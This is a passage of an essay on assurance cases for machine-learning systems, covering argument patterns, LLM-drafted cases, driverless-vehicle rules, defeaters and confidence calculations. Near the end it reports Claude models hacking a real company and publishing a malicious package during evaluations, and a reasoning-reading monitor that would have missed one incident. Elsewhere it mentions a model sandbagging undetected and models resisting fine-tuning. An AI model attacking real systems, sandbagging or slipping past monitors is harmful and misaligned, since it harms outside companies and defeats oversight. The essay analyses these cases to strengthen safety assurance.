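| Causal | People found the cause of a failure and removed it | Training on stickers cured the sticker failures |
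| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit | Misses are rarer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Capability-oriented | Controls or the model's own limits prevent the harm | The reader cannot release the brakes |
| Normative | The developers followed a recognised standard | The team followed AMLAS |

The evidence falls into seven categories: tests and user studies, comparisons with a baseline, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating records, and analysis of the model's internal workings. Lee and colleagues deliberately let the categories overlap because they want authors to state what kind of reasoning each step uses.

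Types of argument differ greatly in strength. One sample normative argument is that the system follows a safety framework and that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The second claim would be extremely hard to prove.

Four patterns combine these types for common problems. In the pattern for discovery-driven evaluation, developers find a hazard by testing, explain it, add a safeguard and test again until the measured risk is below a limit. The other three are for missing ground truth, model updates and conflicting thresholds.

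**No right answers.** A government department normally has two people score each bid for a contract. In the case study, GPT-4o replaces one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the pattern compares the new process with the old one:

MR = R(AI and human) − R(two humans)

The marginal risk (MR) is the risk of review by the AI and a human minus the risk of review by two humans. The developers have to show, with a stated confidence, that MR is no larger than a margin δ. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for the AI and a human, so MR was −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the department can safely adopt the system.

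The numbers don't support a claim that strong. On 200 bids, 0.2% is less than half a bid. Lee and colleagues also set a limit of 5% and report that the system stayed below it with 95% confidence. If inconsistency means the share of bids on which the reviewers disagreed, even five disagreements in 200 would be consistent with a true rate of 5.2% at that confidence. The case study also compares the 5% with the rate of 2.8%, whereas the pattern applies the margin to the difference between the processes. Applied to the difference, a margin of five percentage points would allow the AI and its partner to disagree on 8% of bids.

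Even when the human and GPT-4o agree, both can be wrong. If both favour well-written bids from large companies, they will agree often and small companies will lose. The top claim covers safety and fairness as well as reliability, but the published argument includes rates only for inconsistency.

**Model updates.** The top claim of the continuous-evolution pattern is that the system remains acceptably safe after an update. Its supporting claims are that the team followed its change procedure, that the new version shows no statistically significant deterioration, and that the safety indicators remain within bounds set in advance. The evidence also includes a record of who approved the update.

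The second of those claims is easier to support with a small test. Suppose the old reader misses 1 sign in 100 and the new one misses 3. If each is tested on 100 signs, that difference is not statistically significant, so the new reader would pass. The test for missing ground truth is better here because the developers must show that any deterioration is smaller than δ.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. If each update is allowed a miss rate 5% higher than the last, the rate can double in 15 updates without any single update failing. The fixed bounds on the indicators should catch this, as long as nobody relaxes them. Comparing each version with the first approved one would also catch it.

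**Several thresholds.** A system may have to meet conflicting limits on errors, cost and capability. In the fourth pattern, the author declares in advance how to combine these limits and which takes priority. This matters because a team that has already seen the new reader meet the limit on missed signs but not the limit on false ones will be tempted to decide that false signs matter less.

### Having a language model fill in the pattern

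Redrawing a large case after each change takes a long time. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models*, cite an estimate that the case for an air-traffic control system may have more than 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. They tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in argument patterns.

They first turned each GSN diagram into text a model could process. For example, HasMultiplicity(S1, G3, 1 of *) means that strategy S1 can have any number of goals like G3 beneath it. They then took published patterns and finished cases for five systems. One of these, DeepMind's eye-disease system, was a worked example in the main tests, and the models had to produce cases for the other four.

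In nine experiments, the researchers varied whether the models received the worked example, an explanation of GSN, facts about the system, and the pattern with its rules. They ran each experiment five times and compared the output with the case that human experts had published. With none of this help, no median score was above 0.05 for matching text or 0.23 for similar meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The best combination was the example, the facts and the rules:

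| System | Matching text (GPT-4o / GPT-4 Turbo) | Similar meaning (GPT-4o / GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.57 |
| Messaging server | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.65 |

The high scores for the drone are less impressive than they look, because the finished case evidently shares most of its wording with the pattern and a model could score well by copying. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 for similarity in meaning even when it received only the pattern and its rules, with no facts about the drone. The same experiment gave 0.27 for the infusion pump, which is probably a fairer indication of how much a model needs the facts.

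The most visible errors were in the number of branches. The experts' case for the underwater vehicle has 24 elements, while GPT-4o produced 42 and GPT-4 Turbo produced 18. Odu and colleagues attribute this to labels such as "1..*", which allow any number of copies, so the model has to infer how many hazards there are. GPT-4o also developed two branches that the experts had left undeveloped. An assessor would have to check that any evidence named there exists, because an invented test report is much worse than an acknowledged gap. The models sometimes repeated a goal or left in the symbols that mark a box as unfinished.

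In the study by Odu and colleagues, two co-authors rated the 40 cases from the best experiment on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o's cases averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 3.05, both close to "moderately reasonable". The team recommends that models write first drafts and experts correct them.

Both models are several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Newer models would probably copy structures and count branches more reliably. But Lee and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2025, found that models had difficulty with accuracy and traceable evidence unless people checked the results. A better test would be to change one artefact in a finished case and see whether the model finds every claim that the change affects.

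### When the law changes

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case, consisting of claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, and must monitor and report on the driving system's performance after deployment.

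According to a GlobalAutoRegs report on the forum's March session, the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Officials therefore have to judge arguments, which takes more skill than reading a test result. Sources differ on when the rules take effect. The British government expected early 2027, whereas UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month. The forum had prepared two parallel texts, so both dates may be right.

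The ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* would guide the minister who decides whether a vehicle may drive itself in Great Britain. They cover matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and staying within the system's limits. They don't mention a safety case, but the authorities would receive one through type approval under the UN rules. The consultation closed in September, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

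The standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, which is hard to compare against because ordinary crash statistics include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The consultation cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. That is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than an average driver, but it doesn't show how they compare with a careful one. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the standard more specifically, as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A company that satisfies one country's definition might need a new argument for the other.

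The government decided against a numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets it. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology trade body, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without them, developers have to choose their own thresholds without knowing whether the minister will accept them.

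A new rule can make the argument incomplete even if the model hasn't changed. Under the sixth principle, for example, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Suppose a company has tested its pedestrian detector on 10,000 independent images without a miss, which rules out a miss rate above about 0.03%. If 100 of those images show wheelchair users, the test rules out only a miss rate above about 3% for them. The old report is still accurate, but the company would need a hundred times as many images of wheelchair users to support an equally strong claim about that group.

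EU Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed driverless vehicles for certain uses since 2022. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) describes how the regulation deals with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. It limits where the vehicles may drive, tests the whole system in scenarios instead of examining how components work, and extends testing onto the road and after the vehicles are sold. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainties and that the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

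A serious objection to relying on a dynamic safety case is that monitoring can limit how long a dangerous fault lasts only after somebody has encountered it. An ethics case would then need to show how pedestrians consented to that risk, which PRAISE already treats as one of the hardest claims to support.

The regulation is also loosening. Under a special scheme, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited numbers possible, starting with cars that park themselves. This can undermine a claim about the risk from a whole fleet, but not one about the risk per journey. If 1,500 cars cause one injury every ten years, 150,000 identical cars in the same conditions would cause ten a year.

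The self-parking rules limit speed to 30 km/h, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The operating manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the area where the system works. If a car park's owner adds a ramp, for example, somebody must check its effect before the cars use it. This is change impact analysis applied to the context of a claim, which here is the car park.

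An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act requires risk management and technical documentation but not an assurance case, although a case would be a reasonable way to organise the documents. A substantial modification to a system requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

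Odu and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages assurance cases for medical devices. A 2022 law also lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

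With such a plan, the manufacturer does much of the impact analysis before the change. The manufacturer of an eye-disease system could plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, list the tests to repeat and set the pass marks before seeing any results. A plan helps much less with an unforeseen attack, because the manufacturer could not have described the fix in advance.

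## Recording doubts and judging confidence in the argument

The engineers who write an assurance case usually know of weaknesses that an assessor can't see in the diagram. At the robo-taxi company, one engineer may suspect that the testers photographed too few signs at dusk, and another may not be sure that they loaded the latest version of the sign reader. Each has found an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim. The assessor has to rediscover any deficit the engineers don't report, but if they add every worry to the safety argument, the few claims about missed stop signs will be buried among pages about file versions.

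In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed writing two arguments instead of one. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it deals with its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. They thought that mixing the two produced rambling cases, in which authors included material "just in case" and reviewers overlooked the weak points.

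### Two arguments joined at claim points

An assurance claim point connects the two arguments. In GSN it is a small black rectangle on an arrow, and its position determines what the confidence argument has to show:

| Position of the mark | What needs justifying | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between a claim and its sub-claims | The sub-claims, if true, are enough | Dealing with every credible hazard makes an insulin pump safe for routine use |
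| Between the argument and its context | The context is appropriate and free of errors | The list of the pump's hazards is complete and correct |
| Between a claim and its evidence | The evidence suits the claim and is trustworthy | A stress test covers the right forces, and the testers followed the procedure |

At each mark, the author gives reasons for confidence, shows that somebody has looked for deficits, and argues that the remaining ones are acceptable. A deficit can be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument would still hold if it did. The pattern lets the author use either reason alone.

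The insulin pump example shows that this is too generous. A patient might alter the pump, and the design document would then no longer describe it. Hawkins and colleagues answer that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. The last reason is much stronger than the others. Patients who alter their pumps have little reason to tell the manufacturer, so the absence of reports is weak evidence, but an author following the pattern could rely on it alone.

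If a deficit isn't acceptable, the developers can change the system, restrict its use, add independent evidence or improve the evidence they have. To address the missing dusk photographs, they could make the taxis rely on the map of junctions, keep them off the road at dusk, add a formal proof or photograph more signs.

SCSC added claim points to the GSN standard in 2021, and York's general pattern for ML components already had six of them. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the idea with marks that connect the argument about a design to a separate argument about how people operate it. The 2011 paper's only evidence that the separation helps is "preliminary experience" of clearer arguments and a smaller core.

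### How a doubt changes the argument

A defeater records a doubt more directly, by attaching it to the node in question. There are three main types, and the sign reader could face all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. A taxi has driven past a clean, visible stop sign.
- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. The testers used last month's version.
- An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. The test was sound, but every photograph was taken in daylight and the claim covers the night.

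The 2021 paper *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* observes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, as they question their own arguments. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires engineers to write the defeaters down. It also requires the sub-claims at each step, together with a side-claim that states what else has to be true, to guarantee the claim above them. When the argument addresses each hazard in turn, the side-claim is that the analysis found all the hazards.

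Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require a finished case to be "indefeasible", which means that its authors have considered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Doubts too small to matter may remain.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the process with an electric light. The claim is that a newly fitted light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. A side-claim is that nothing else needs checking. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-claim, objecting that all three parts might work today but fail soon.

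Until somebody resolves the defeater, the software treats the side-claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top. The team can show that the bulb is an LED, which lasts a long time, but nobody has examined how long the switch and wiring will last, so the defeater stays open. The team has to rewrite the claim to specify how long the light must work, and then argue for that.

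A team that investigates a defeater can refute it, or sustain it and change the system or the argument. It can also accept the doubt as a residual risk and record in writing why the risk is tolerable. The team keeps refuted defeaters in the file because later reviewers may have the same doubt.

Doubts about a network are much harder to resolve than doubts about a light. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and they leave machine learning to other papers. Nobody understands the sign reader's weights that well. A reviewer could attach the defeater "the network may rely on something other than the sign", and the company could narrow this doubt with tests but probably never refute it. The company would then have to leave the case open forever or accept this doubt, one of its largest, under a rule meant for small doubts.

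### A cyber safety case under challenge

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the template of Goemans and colleagues, which argues that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They expanded the part about novel attacks, which nobody can test for in advance, with invented details:

- N1: The developer detects a novel kind of attack and takes the model offline within seven days.
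- N2: Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- N3: The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- N4: The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.
- Side-claim: These steps follow one another without delay.

One defeater for N2 is that attackers try to stay hidden and sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices. The evidence for N4 is a successful drill, but one defeater is that a company might not follow its emergency plan when a real shutdown would cost it money.

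Barrett and colleagues think the defeater against N2 would probably be sustained. To show how the method handles residual doubt, they assume instead that monitoring finds the attacks and that only a minor doubt remains about how quickly. But a doubt about speed isn't minor in this argument, because the three periods already add up to seven days, and N1 is false if detection takes two days instead of one.

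They also run into a circular problem. Accepting a residual doubt requires an estimate of the risk, but the doubt is about attacks nobody has imagined yet. They suggest arguing instead that society could withstand and recover from such an attack, which would need different evidence.

The template itself came with eight defeaters, and Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely each was to be sustained:

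| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks may develop faster than monitoring | 71% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Victims may not disclose serious attacks | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Combined scores may miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Attackers' own data may invalidate the evaluation | 73% |
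| The model may scheme and resist fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities | 19% |

Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, produced the estimates, playing experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies received a summary of one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. Barrett and colleagues first tested the method on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. Its forecasts were better calibrated than the human forecasts they compared them with.

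Ten repetitions gave similar results, typically within about five percentage points, but that shows only that the method is repeatable. Seven very different worries received almost the same probability, which suggests that the model had little information to base its estimates on. The wording may also be part of the reason, since a claim that something "may" happen is nearly always true. Fifty copies of one model also overlook the same things. Scheming received the lowest estimate, but Astra has since sandbagged undetected when testers pushed it to.

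The list of defeaters is more useful than the percentages. A developer can respond to the defeater "victims may not disclose serious attacks" by arranging to receive confidential reports, whether its probability is 69% or 40%. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to reduce or remove most of the eight defeaters.

### Putting a number on confidence

A manager deciding whether to release a model would like to know how confident to be in the top claim. Assurance 2.0 lets authors give each piece of evidence and each side-claim a probability and combine them in one of two ways:

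Product: P(claim) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Sum of doubts: P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − Pₙ)]

The product assumes that the parts are independent. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit whether they are or not. (Barrett and colleagues say the limit is exact for independent doubts, but it is exact only if no two doubts can be true together. Two independent doubts of 10% leave 81% confidence, not 80%.)

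The seven-day argument needs seven such numbers, three for evidence and four for side-claims. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence, and further doubts about the side-claims, multiplying the numbers gave a confidence of 0.2, while adding up the doubts left a confidence of zero. For 95% confidence in N1, all seven numbers would have to be about 99.3%. A case with 100 parts would need about 99.95% for each to reach the same confidence.

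More careful arguments can therefore score worse. An author who rates one broad claim at 95% gets a score of 95%. If the author replaces it with ten specific claims rated at 99% each, the product is about 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to adjust the result upwards for this, but the score then depends partly on how large an adjustment the author thinks is fair.

### When claims share evidence

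Multiplication also goes wrong when several claims depend on the same thing. Suppose the taxi company needs its sign reader to work in rain, in fog and at night, and one contractor labelled the test images for all three. There is an 8% chance that the labels are bad, in which case none of the three claims has any support. If the labels are good, each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. Confidence in each claim is then

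0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 90%

Multiplying the three gives about 73%. But the labels are good for all three claims or bad for all three, so the correct figure is

0.92 × 0.98³ ≈ 87%

Multiplying the probabilities gives too pessimistic a result here. The result becomes dangerously optimistic if the company instead offers three lines of support for one claim, any of which would be enough, and all three use the same labels. They might be a test report, a comparison with the old reader and proofs around sample images.

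| | If the company treats them as independent | Allowing for the shared labels |
|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | 73% | 87% |
| Any one is enough | 99.9% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the real doubt is 8%, about 80 times what the company thinks it is. The 2011 paper on claim points recommends checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit, and an error this large is a good reason to check before calculating anything.

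Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence E₂ adds to a first piece E₁ in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

New evidence helps most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose the first test leaves the company 80% confident that the reader is good. A good reader would pass a second test on similar images 99% of the time and a bad one 94% of the time, so a pass raises confidence only to 81%. A good reader would pass a trial in another city 95% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so a pass there raises confidence to about 93%.

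### For and against the numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence by altering the inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby report that all 12 could produce implausible results, and suspect that the methods fail because they are meant to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time. Assurance 2.0 checks the logic first, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to do better, but in 2024 they had not yet tried it on the same examples.

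Practitioners are mostly sceptical of numerical methods too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of these methods, one had a positive view and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a test report or an expert's judgement to one reliable number. The practitioner who liked the methods had used Bayesian networks, which can represent claims that depend on one another, and had found that experts could supply useful probabilities.

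A simpler measure is to count defeaters. If a team has listed eight and resolved three, its confidence is written 3|8. This avoids inventing probabilities, but it doesn't account for how much each defeater matters. A team could get from 3|8 to 13|18 by adding ten trivial defeaters and resolving them all, while the five serious ones remained unresolved. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that confidence should depend on the severity of the defeaters as well as their number, which is sensible but requires the kind of judgement that counting was supposed to avoid.

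The best reason to put numbers on confidence is that they help people decide what to work on. Bloomfield and colleagues use them to find the weakest parts of an argument and to decide where cheaper evidence is acceptable, not to approve a system. An engineer who has to choose between 60% and 90% confidence in a claim about monitoring may realise that nobody has tested the monitoring.

Putting a number on prior confidence can also reduce the testing that a system needs, as it did for the sign reader. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who starts 95% confident that a system has no critical faults can treat n failure-free hours as support for about 10n more, instead of roughly n. But an assessor has much less basis for that 95% with a neural network than with an ordinary program.

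### A context node that was false

In 2026, a false assumption about a test led to attacks on real companies. Anthropic was measuring its Claude models' hacking skills with exercises built by the testing company Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

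An argument that these exercises were harmless might have looked like this:

- V1: Running the exercise harms nobody outside it.
- VC1 (context): The exercise is a simulation with no internet access.
- V2: Every machine that the model can attack belongs to the exercise.
- V3: If the model finds that a target is real, it stops.

Node VC1 was false, and V2 failed with it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

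A GSN context box has no evidence beneath it, so an assessor could easily have read VC1 as background. An assurance claim point on its arrow would have required someone to explain why the statement was trustworthy. The prompt can't justify that trust, because it only repeats the statement. A record of someone trying to reach the internet from every machine the model could use would have been a good reason to trust the statement. Anthropic says careful checks of all access paths before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

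In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It changed its view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

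V3 was therefore also false. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so correcting VC1 would have been enough to protect the companies. But an assessor who stopped there would have left V3 in the argument as a second line of defence that didn't work.

One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it reads the model's reasoning, which led it to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor is therefore not fully independent of the model, and multiplying the chance that the model errs by the chance that the monitor errs would greatly overstate the protection, as with the shared labels.

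Even the count of incidents had a defeater, because the July figure came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts that left out another set involving internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Do assurance cases lead to better decisions?

The evidence that recording doubts and diagramming arguments improves decisions is mostly indirect. Graydon's survey of formal assurance arguments found more speculation about their benefits than proof. His study with Holloway similarly found that inventors of numerical methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or on historical cases. A study comparing assessors who work with and without an argument pattern would provide better evidence, especially if it also counted the unsafe systems they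 approved.

In an encouraging anecdote from Barrett and colleagues, outside reviewers of a missile defence system's safety case found that the system could launch a missile inadvertently. Someone involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. This supports independent review, but the same people might have found the fault without an assurance case.

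The reviewers' mindset matters because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Developers write a safety case to show that their system is safe, which can affect the evidence they choose. For example, a team that expects its model to lack a hacking skill may pick test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the skill. If the tasks are too hard, the low scores will seem to confirm that the model lacks it.

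*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists weaknesses of current practice such as confirmation bias, cases written after the system is finished, and cases that are only paperwork. Argument patterns can make it easier to produce a case that is only paperwork. For example, the confidence pattern has a slot for remaining deficits, which an author in a hurry can fill with "none known". Automatic tools could fill it even faster, although the models that Odu and colleagues tested in 2024 still fell short of human experts.

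Hawkins replies that the remedy is a better process in which authors look for ways the system may be unsafe, rather than a new notation. Defenders of Assurance 2.0 reply that it does direct people to look for them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) argues that actively searching for defeaters reduces confirmation bias, and that confidence should rest on the positive argument, the objections and the residual doubts together, rather than on one measure. Language models may help with the search. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes experience of using them to generate defeaters.

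Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial. The developers argue for safety as a defence lawyer would, and challengers look for flaws as a prosecutor would, so their biases roughly cancel. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from inside the team, from elsewhere in the organisation and then from outside it.

This works only if the challenger and the developers are reasonably well matched. An internal challenger has the same employer as the developers and perhaps the same release date. Outside reviewers are more independent, but they may see only the documents the company chooses to show them. The person whose launch is being delayed by a defeater shouldn't decide whether it is refuted or small enough to accept.
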